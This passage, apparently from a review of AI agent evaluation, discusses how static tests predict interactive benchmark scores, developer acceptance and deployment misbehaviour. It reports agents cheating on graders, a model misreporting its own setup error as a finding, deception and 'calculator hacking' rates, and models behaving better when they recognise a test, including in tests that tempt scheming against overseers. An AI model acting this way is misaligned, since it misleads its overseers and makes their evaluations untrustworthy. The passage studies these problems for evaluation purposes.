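| Grader | Use the same definition of success, and try the grader on a correct solution and on an agent that does nothing |
| Cheating | Keep answers and test files out of reach, use new tasks and inspect the logs |

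A static version can't include every feature of the harness, since the model has no tools. A tester can work around this by giving the same model, in a single prompt, the evidence that an agent collected in an interactive run and asking for the final action. If the model now succeeds more often, the evidence was sufficient and something about the interactive run made it harder to use. If the model still fails, the tester can add the missing evidence to see whether the search caused the failure.

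Testing on a second harness matters because the effect of test format on GLM changed direction between harnesses in SafeActBench's closest comparison. Controlling the information available to the agent matters just as much. UniACE kept the models and harness fixed, but its saved pages were also easier to search than the live web.

To detect cheating, NIST (2025) encourages testers to examine transcripts and publish what they find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more automatic by building detectable shortcuts into tasks, so that software can record when an agent takes one. This method doesn't rely on a model judge to recognise cheating, but it would presumably miss an agent that found a different shortcut.

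Comparing format effects between two models takes even more data than comparing their scores, because it involves four scores, one for each model in each format. If each score comes from 100 tasks run once and the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in format effects can be as wide as ±20 points.

Cost is a serious obstacle to doing this properly. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, one evaluation on Online-Mind2Web cost more than $450 on average. At that price, the interactive half alone would cost about $27,000 for six models in two harnesses with five runs per task.

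## Predicting interactive scores from static tests

Interactive tests are expensive, so developers would like a cheap static test that predicts their results. Such a test doesn't have to resemble an agent's work. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well because both increase with age. But bigger shoes won't improve a child's reading, and shoe size is little help in identifying the best readers in a single class.

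A static test can likewise predict agents' scores without reproducing what agents do, as long as its scores depend on whatever makes some models better agents than others. Faults in the interactive benchmark carry over into the predictions. If the benchmark's grader wrongly rejects good work, a perfect predictor will predict that wrong score. Predicting a benchmark score is also different from predicting how well an agent will do in real use.

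### How PACE chooses its questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict agents' scores from 100 static questions. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, on about 44,000 questions from 19 static benchmarks. The questions cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, planning and understanding images.

The scores to be predicted came from four agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified requires agents to repair software, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds images to the problem reports. In SWT-Bench, agents write tests that expose a reported fault. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools. All 14 models used the same harness, OpenHands.

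For each agent benchmark, the method first gives every static question *i* a relevance score |ρ*ᵢ*|, where ρ*ᵢ* is Spearman's correlation between the models' results on that question and their scores on the agent benchmark. Because the method ignores the sign of ρ*ᵢ*, it can select a question that better agents get wrong more often.

Each question also gets a leverage score *hᵢ*. Singular value decomposition summarises the whole table of results as a few underlying patterns, and *hᵢ* measures how much question *i* contributes to them. The method then makes one list of the questions with the highest |ρ*ᵢ*| and another of those with the highest *hᵢ* × |ρ*ᵢ*|. Together, the lists contain 100 different questions.

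A linear regression turns the answers into a prediction. If *x*ₘ is the list of model *m*'s results on the selected questions and *y*ₘ is its score on the agent benchmark, the regression looks for weights *w* that minimise

Σ(*w* · *x*ₘ − *y*ₘ)²

A handful of models is too few to determine 100 separate weights, so the method condenses each model's results into fewer dimensions and penalises large weights. It also fits the regression to 300 resampled versions of the agent scores, because a score based on a few hundred tasks is uncertain. Each of the two lists of questions produces its own prediction, and the final prediction is their weighted average. A separate regression predicts which of two models is better from the differences between their answers.

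### Testing PACE on models it has not seen

Song and colleagues left out one model, built the predictor from the other 13, predicted the missing model's score, and repeated this for all 14. They chose the questions again each time, which matters because with 44,000 questions and only 13 models, hundreds of irrelevant questions could correlate at 0.7 or more with the agent scores by luck. If the missing model's results had been used to choose the questions, the same luck would have made its score look predictable.

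Song and colleagues repeated both the selection and the regression without the missing model, so the main result passes this check. A smaller doubt concerns two settings, the weight given to each list's prediction and the number of questions on each list. They chose these by "held-out validation" but don't describe a separate round of testing for them. If they used the same 14 predictions to choose the settings and to report the accuracy, the reported accuracy is probably a little too high.

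| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84 |

Predicting an interactive score with PACE costs far less than measuring it. At the prices in the paper, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while 100 static questions cost a dollar or two. Getting the same accuracy by running a random sample of the agent tasks costs about 100 times as much as using PACE. The savings apply only to new models, because PACE first needs both static and interactive results for the models it learns from.

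PACE's low average error is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard regression method that selects its own questions. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true scores, yet their average error was 2.8 points, not much worse than PACE's 2.1. The 14 models must have had similar scores, so even a method that could hardly rank them had a small average error.

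A useful comparison would be to predict that each new model will score the average of the others. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) calls this a "relatively strong baseline" for a similar problem, but Song and colleagues don't report it. Their closest result is Lasso with its strongest penalty, which had an average rank correlation of zero and an average error of 7.5 points across the four benchmarks, about twice PACE's error.

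The rank correlations are therefore better evidence that PACE works, although they come from only 14 models. For SWE-bench Verified, the correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. It also fell to 0.39 without the resampling step, so this result seems fragile.

A buyer can use the average error to judge when a predicted lead is large enough to trust. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, an average error of 3.8 points means that a model with a predicted 5-point lead will actually be the worse one about 23% of the time, compared with about 1% for a 15-point lead. PACE is therefore much more reliable for eliminating weak candidates than for choosing between the best two.

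The questions selected to predict SWE-bench Verified scores illustrate how a static test can predict performance on a task without resembling it. Of the 100 questions, 34 come from a test of understanding web pages and 29 from a set of visual puzzles, although the agent's task is to repair code using only text. Song and colleagues suggest that nearly all the models can answer the ordinary coding questions, while their results on the visual ones still differ. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that repairing code requires visual skill.

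### Why whole benchmarks can fail

A few months earlier, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *APTBench*. They compared scores on general benchmarks with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a command-line benchmark and two parts of τ²-bench. Most correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

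But the general scores came from base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. The agent scores came from the finished versions of the same models. Two similar base models can become very different agents if one developer puts more effort into training for agent work. PACE avoids this problem by giving the same finished model both kinds of test.

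The general benchmarks were also close to saturated. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60. When models vary little on one test, its correlation with another test falls even if the underlying relationship is unchanged, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose a static test has a correlation of 0.8 with agent scores across a wide range of models. Then *r*² is 0.64, so of every 100 units of variance in agent scores, the static test accounts for 64 and leaves 36 unexplained. If we keep only strong models, whose static scores have a quarter of the original spread, the 64 units shrink to a sixteenth, or 4, because variance scales with the square of the spread. The other 36 remain, so the new *r*² is 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1, and the correlation is only 0.32.

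| Spread of static scores | Variation accounted for | Other variation | *r*² | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Half | 16 | 36 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| A quarter | 4 | 36 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Range restriction can't by itself turn a positive correlation negative, but it can weaken one enough for chance to do so. Qin and colleagues had at most 12 models, and in a sample of 12, a true correlation of 0.32 would come out negative about one time in six. Because much the same models appear in every comparison, one unlucky sample could make many of the correlations negative. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that models with better general scores tend to be worse agents, though this doesn't prove that the true relationship is positive.

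PACE also used only strong models, yet its predictions ranked them fairly well. Choosing individual questions probably helped, because a benchmark's overall score gives every question equal weight, including those all the models get right. PACE can pick the few on which the models still differ. Song and colleagues don't report how well the overall scores on their 19 static benchmarks would have predicted the same agent results, so the benefit of selecting questions is uncertain.

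Qin and colleagues built their own static tests from records of successful agent runs, including runs that repaired software. In one kind of question, a base model reads the first part of a run and chooses the next step. For example, the right choice might be to rerun the script that reproduces a fault, while the wrong options are steps from later in the same run. In other questions, the model has to give the next command or locate a fault in the code.

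Scores on these questions correlated positively, and much more strongly, with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison isn't quite fair to the general benchmarks, because it left out several models whose base versions were not public. But it suggests that a static test can predict agents' scores better if its questions resemble the decisions agents make. Semi-online evaluation seems to improve predictions for phone agents in a similar way.

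### Long documents and long tasks

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at reading long texts predicts agent performance, since an agent's history can grow to the length of a book. It compared ten models' scores on three static tests of long-text reading with their scores on General AgentBench, the paper's own collection of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. It reports weak correlations, except for a moderate one between one reading test and the reasoning tasks, which also involve finding facts in long documents.

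Their method makes these results hard to interpret. For each pair of models, they measured the size of the score difference on each test, ignoring which model was ahead, and then correlated these sizes across the two tests. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 40 on a static test and 40, 30 and 10 as agents. The differences are 10, 20 and 30 points on both tests, so this method gives a correlation of 1, although the static test ranks the models in the reverse of their order as agents.

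Ordinary correlations, calculated from the average scores in the paper, are higher. The correlation is about 0.69 when agents have only the tools for each kind of task, and about 0.46 when they have to choose from the tools for every kind. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

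Gemini 2.5 Pro has a large effect on these figures. It had the best average on the reading tests, but its average agent score fell from 44.4 to 32.4 when it had to choose from all the tools. Excluding it raises the lower correlation from 0.46 to about 0.70. It would still be wrong to exclude it, because a buyer might have chosen it for its reading scores.

The type of agent task may matter too. Li and colleagues found that static and interactive scores were most weakly related for coding and tool use, but their static tests measured only reading. PACE could draw on questions about code, planning and other subjects. Three of its four agent benchmarks involve software, so its success is only modest evidence that 100 static questions could predict how well a model would handle customers, attack a defended network or control a robot.

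### Predicting an improvement

A developer may also want to predict whether a change to an agent will help. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) studied this at NVIDIA in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, using agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent can open when a task needs it. For example, a company might write a skill for diagnosing faults in its own systems.

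Two static reviews scored each skill without running it. One applied about 50 fixed checks, such as whether the document had a limitations section. The other used a language model to judge qualities such as the clarity of the instructions. The researchers then ran agents on the same tasks with and without the skill and called the score difference the skill's lift. Across 947 pairs of runs, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.53 without the skill and 0.75 with it. That score partly measures whether the agent found and followed the skill, but accuracy and task success alone still rose by 0.18.

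For the 62 skills with both kinds of result, the rank correlation between lift and the fixed-rule score was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.23). The correlation between lift and the language model's score was −0.03, with nearly the same interval. The static reviews therefore barely helped predict which skills would improve an agent most.

Range restriction may be part of the reason, since the fixed-rule scores in the wider set of 145 skills had a standard deviation of only 4.9 points out of 100. Lift is also harder to predict than an agent's overall score because it depends on how well the agent would have done without the skill, which no one can learn from reading the skill's instructions. Even a well-written guide has no lift if the agent already does the task perfectly. In one comparison, Kevin and colleagues found that lift shrank when they switched to a stronger model, because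 the model needed less help. The same document would get the same static score with either model.

Static review can also miss side effects. A public skill for removing secrets from conversation records passed all 11 checks in one review. In a trial run, the agent removed a fake password-like key from the final file but left it in an intermediate one. The run got full marks on the ordinary measures of accuracy, and the researchers found the leak only by inspecting the files. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such leaks are.

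These results suggest caution in using a static proxy to decide whether a small change to an agent was worthwhile. They are not strong evidence against PACE, because it predicts the scores of models and has never been used to judge instructions.

### When a proxy stops working

A proxy relies on a relationship fitted to existing models, which a new model may not follow. Song and colleagues' test of this is fairly easy, because 11 of the 14 models have a close relative from the same company among the other 13, as Claude Opus 4.5 does in Opus 4.6. Leaving out every model from one company, or all the newest models, would better test whether PACE works on unfamiliar models.

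*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a harder test of this kind, for methods that estimate a model's score on a static benchmark from a small selection of its questions. The researchers fitted the methods to weaker models and applied them to the strongest 30%. All but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. Predicting an agent's score from a different benchmark should be harder still, so a buyer shouldn't assume that PACE will work for models far stronger than those it was fitted to.

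Extrapolation has worked in some cases. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that simple benchmarks predicted agents' scores well, and that HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, contributed heavily to the predictions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method reduces each model's benchmark scores to three dimensions, fits a curve to the lower scores and extends it upwards. But the study used models available in 2024, when developers put less effort into training for agent work than they do now. If a new training method makes a model more persistent or better at recovering from errors without changing its answers to static questions, the curve will underestimate its score as an agent.

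PACE also predicts the same score for a model whichever agent harness a company plans to use, because static questions don't use one. But MiMo's score on WildClawBench changed by 18 points between two harnesses. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts success on individual coding tasks, accounts for the harness by treating it and the model as separate inputs. To account for it, PACE would need new agent results from each harness, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only one.

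Developers can also spoil a proxy by optimising for it. If a company trains its model on the 63 visual questions in the SWE-bench Verified proxy, the predicted score may rise even though the model is no better at repairing code. The same can happen if the company improves its model's vision for other reasons. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly or drawing a new set for each test. These measures would make it harder to train on the questions deliberately, but they wouldn't help if the model had improved at visual puzzles in general.

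This is a particular concern when monitoring a model during training, one of the uses Song and colleagues propose. A developer who keeps whichever version has the highest predicted score is optimising for the proxy, even without training on its questions. Occasionally running the interactive benchmark as well would show whether the actual score was still rising with the predicted one.

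## Predicting how agents behave in deployment

PACE can predict scores on some interactive benchmarks, but a company that deploys an agent may want to know whether its programmers will accept the agent's code, whether users will prefer the new model to the old one, or how often the agent will deceive someone. Few studies have compared test results with outcomes like these, and most of those studies concern coding agents or chatbots.

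### Ranking, success rate and rare behaviour

Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast an outcome measured elsewhere. It depends on the outcome, the people using the agent and the models compared, so a claim about it should specify all three. A coding test could be good at predicting which of ten models will write code that a bank accepts, but bad at predicting which of the best two will save a hobbyist more time.

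It also matters what kind of prediction the test is supposed to make.

| Prediction | Suitable measure of error |
|---|---|
| Which model will do better | Share of pairs of models in the wrong order |
| How often a model will succeed | Average difference between predicted and actual success, in percentage points |
| How often a model will do something rare and harmful | Ratio between the predicted and actual rates |

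A test can rank models perfectly but overstate every success rate, since the order stays the same if every model's rate drops by the same amount in deployment. A company that knew the size of the drop could subtract it from the next model's test score, provided that model's rate dropped by the same amount.

Rates of rare behaviour are better compared as ratios, because the differences in percentage points are tiny. If one model deletes a customer's files in 2 of every 100,000 tasks and another does so in 20, the difference is less than 0.02 points, but the second model is ten times as likely to delete files. A test of 100 tasks has only a 2% chance of catching even one deletion by the second model.

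Outcomes are also available only for deployed models. If a company releases a model only when it does well on a test, the company never learns whether the models it held back would have been fine. The released models also tend to have similar scores, which weakens any correlation between scores and outcomes (range restriction).

### Passing the tests and passing review

On a real project, code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would also need approval from a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code). METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's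 500 issues. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but the maintainers would have merged their patches for only about 21%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so part of the gap comes from their strictness or inconsistency. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduces the average gap from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

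The adjustment is imprecise because it rests on so few human patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. That uncertainty alone could put the gap anywhere from about 18 to 30 points, so the tests clearly overstate acceptance.

The tests were also a poor guide to which new models were improvements. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 of the 95 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of its patches now worked but had poor code quality, for example because they ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, about the same as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

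It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The study has no results for models released in 2026.

The agents produced their patches interactively and only the standard for success changed, so this gap isn't a format effect. However, the review removed one kind of interaction by giving the agents only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and submits a better version. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the gains from written comments in ConvCodeWorld suggest a chance to revise would help too.

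### Time saved by developers

A patch that a maintainer would reject may still save a developer some work, and an acceptable one may take so long to check that it saves none. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* minutes alone. With an agent, the developer spends *c* minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the result is unusable. If the agent succeeds on a share *s* of tasks, the average time is

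*c* + (1 − *s*)*T*

so the agent saves time only if *s* is greater than *c*/*T*. Let *T* be 60 minutes and *c* be 20. With *s* at 56%, the average model's test score in the maintainer review, the developer would need 46 minutes, a saving of 23%. With *s* at 21%, the unadjusted acceptance rate, the developer would need 67 minutes and would have been faster without the agent. This is too pessimistic if a failed attempt is still a useful start, but it shows how a modest error in the success rate can turn a predicted saving into a loss.

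METR measured how AI affected developers' speed in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a reader of the benchmark might have expected AI to save a lot of time.

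A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero. The change from the first trial is consistent with improved tools, but chance could explain some of it.

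The second trial probably understates the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, saving 20% of the total time. If developers withheld half of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be only 12.5%.

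A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from joining. Timing the work had become harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The trials are good evidence that a benchmark score can't be read directly as time saved. They can't show whether better scores predict larger time savings, because each trial measured the effect of the tools its developers used and didn't compare models. Testing this would require randomly assigning several models to similar developers, which would be expensive, and the models might be out of date by the time the results appeared.

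### Ratings from developers

User ratings are much easier to collect. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied people who used a web version of the OpenHands coding agent for their own work. When the agent stopped, the site invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, but users rated only 1,747 sessions, giving an average of 4.07 stars.

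The researchers compared models by giving different ones to different users. To make use of the unrated sessions, they trained a program to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent had saved its code to the shared project. They then estimated each model's average rating as

mean actual rating + λ × (mean predicted rating of unrated sessions − mean predicted rating of rated sessions)

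where λ, which they calculated from the data, determines how much weight the predictions get. If the program predicts lower ratings for the unrated sessions, the estimate falls. Comparing predictions for both groups also cancels out any constant error in the program. For the switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, this narrowed the confidence interval for the change in ratings from between −4% and 12% to between 2% and 8%.

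Chen and colleagues then sorted the sessions into seven kinds of task and matched each kind with a benchmark. They did this for two switches, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 and from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. The table shows the four kinds of task on which users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5.

| Task | Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4: ratings (%) | Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4: benchmark (%) | Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: ratings (%) | Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: benchmark (%) |
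|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing vaguely described problems | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing a program from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred it on only three kinds of task. The model with the higher benchmark score also had the higher user rating in four of the seven comparisons, barely more than the half expected by chance.

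Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between changes in benchmark scores and changes in ratings was 0.66 for the first switch. For the second, even the sign is in doubt. The paper reports −0.11 in its text and −0.18 in its table, but the correlation calculated from the table's individual figures is about +0.3, or about −0.35 without the task of fixing a project's automatic build and test system.

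The contrast between 0.66 and −0.11 is weak evidence. With only seven data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.2 to 0.9 and from −0.8 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be the same for both switches. The correlations also measure only whether a new model's gains come on the same kinds of task in both settings, which is a narrower question than whether benchmarks rank models correctly, and they involve only three models.

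Rated sessions contained more messages than unrated ones, so the ratings may underrepresent people who gave up early. This could affect the models unequally, because GPT-5's users sent 32% fewer messages. A user may also give five stars to code that fails a week later, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture the quality of the work. They tested only one harness.

Most of these benchmarks, though described as static, let an agent run commands and see the results, which makes them interactive in the sense used here. They lack a person who asks for changes, loses patience or has an opinion about style. An environment that responds isn't enough to predict what users will like.

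### An organisation's own work

An organisation can also test agents by giving them work it already does and grading the results as it would grade its staff's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with its own tasks. It also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it could check whether models with similar scores did equally good work.

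In October 2026, two models with similar index scores performed similarly on Epoch's own work. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both met an average of 65% of the requirements.

A month later, their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again about level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

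The October test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If a test of that size finds a 17-point gap between two models, the true average gap may be quite different. For example, if the gap on individual tasks has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 7.5 points, and the true average gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points.

The index could also hide real differences between models with similar totals, because they can have different strengths. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. An organisation that needs a model mostly for software engineering will probably find the software engineering scores more useful than the total.

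A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the jobs. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The rest of the work would be useless until an employee noticed the mistake.

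The choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what models still can't do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

Testing different work can reverse the ranking. GDPx, a benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they consider it bad at software engineering. Both tests use realistic professional work, so it is too vague to claim that a test predicts performance on "real work". A law firm and a software company could reasonably choose different models.

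Success rates vary even more with the type of work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fable 5 completed 91% of the airline tasks in the Japanese version of τ²-bench, so a high success rate on routine customer service is a poor predictor of how often the same model can complete a freelance project to a professional standard.

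The best agent at the index's release scored only 2.5%, but the newer models also had better harnesses, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by five projects, which could be chance.

### Replaying real conversations

These comparisons all concern how well an agent does its work. A model's skill doesn't determine how often it will lie about what it has done or produce forbidden content, and such behaviour may be too rare for an ordinary benchmark to measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way for OpenAI to use conversations with an earlier model to forecast how often a new one will behave this way.

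The researchers take a random sample of real conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit checks for new ones. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the resulting rates with the forecast.

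In its basic form this is a static test, because the new model's reply doesn't change its later inputs. Its advantage over other static tests is that the inputs come from the use the tester wants to predict. But the conversation so far contains the old model's replies, much as an open-loop phone test contains the expert's actions. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

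The researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after those models were released, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

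That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecast that each rate will stay the same would probably also correlate well. Williams and colleagues compared this forecast with replaying conversations for GPT-5.4. Replaying was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was not significantly better (*p* = 0.66).

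Replay was more useful when behaviour changed, beating the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, nobody knows beforehand which categories these will be. Unlike the no-change forecast, replay can also predict the direction of a change, and it was right in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, replay was right 12 times and the usual test seven times.

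The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its actual behaviour had to come from the test software or from chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test software can therefore distort a forecast of misbehaviour just as it distorts a capability score, even when the inputs are real.

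### Agents with tools and very rare events

The main forecasts cover ChatGPT conversations and exclude OpenAI's coding agent, business customers and conversations with attached files. An agent's conversation is harder to replay because the agent's next action may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

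Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of tool calls in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. The simulator could see the original session and a database of earlier tool results. It could also run commands on a copy of the code from the date of the session, and it had read-only access to some online services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

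When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This is encouraging, but reproducing a known model's behaviour is easier than forecasting a new model's, and a new model may take actions that the old sessions don't cover.

Sample size limits what replay can rule out. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

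Testers can look for rare failures by using situations that make those failures more likely, but they then need another way to estimate how often such situations arise in deployment. OpenAI built such tests from real incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improving the model's test results led to safer behaviour in deployment. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so it's hard to say how well the test scores predicted the improvement.

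Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not accurate enough to tell apart models that misbehave at similar rates.

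### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Let *q* be the share of test cases in which the model thinks it is in a test. Let *m*₁ be its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and *m*₀ its rate in the others. The test then measures

*qm*₁ + (1 − *q*)*m*₀

Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time otherwise. If it almost never suspects a test in deployment, it will misbehave there about 2% of the time.

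| Share of test cases recognised | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 27% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Running more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error. The error can also make a model look worse than it would be in deployment, if the model responds to a test as if less were at stake and behaves worse in it.

Current models can recognise most tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests or real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test they tried, including SWE-bench. It mainly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It often mistook real conversations for tests because the user was trying out the model or wanted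 help with schoolwork.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested during the task. In tests designed to tempt a model into scheming against its overseers, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 27% of cases, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. The model could have noticed the tests more often than that, since a model may notice a test without writing that down.

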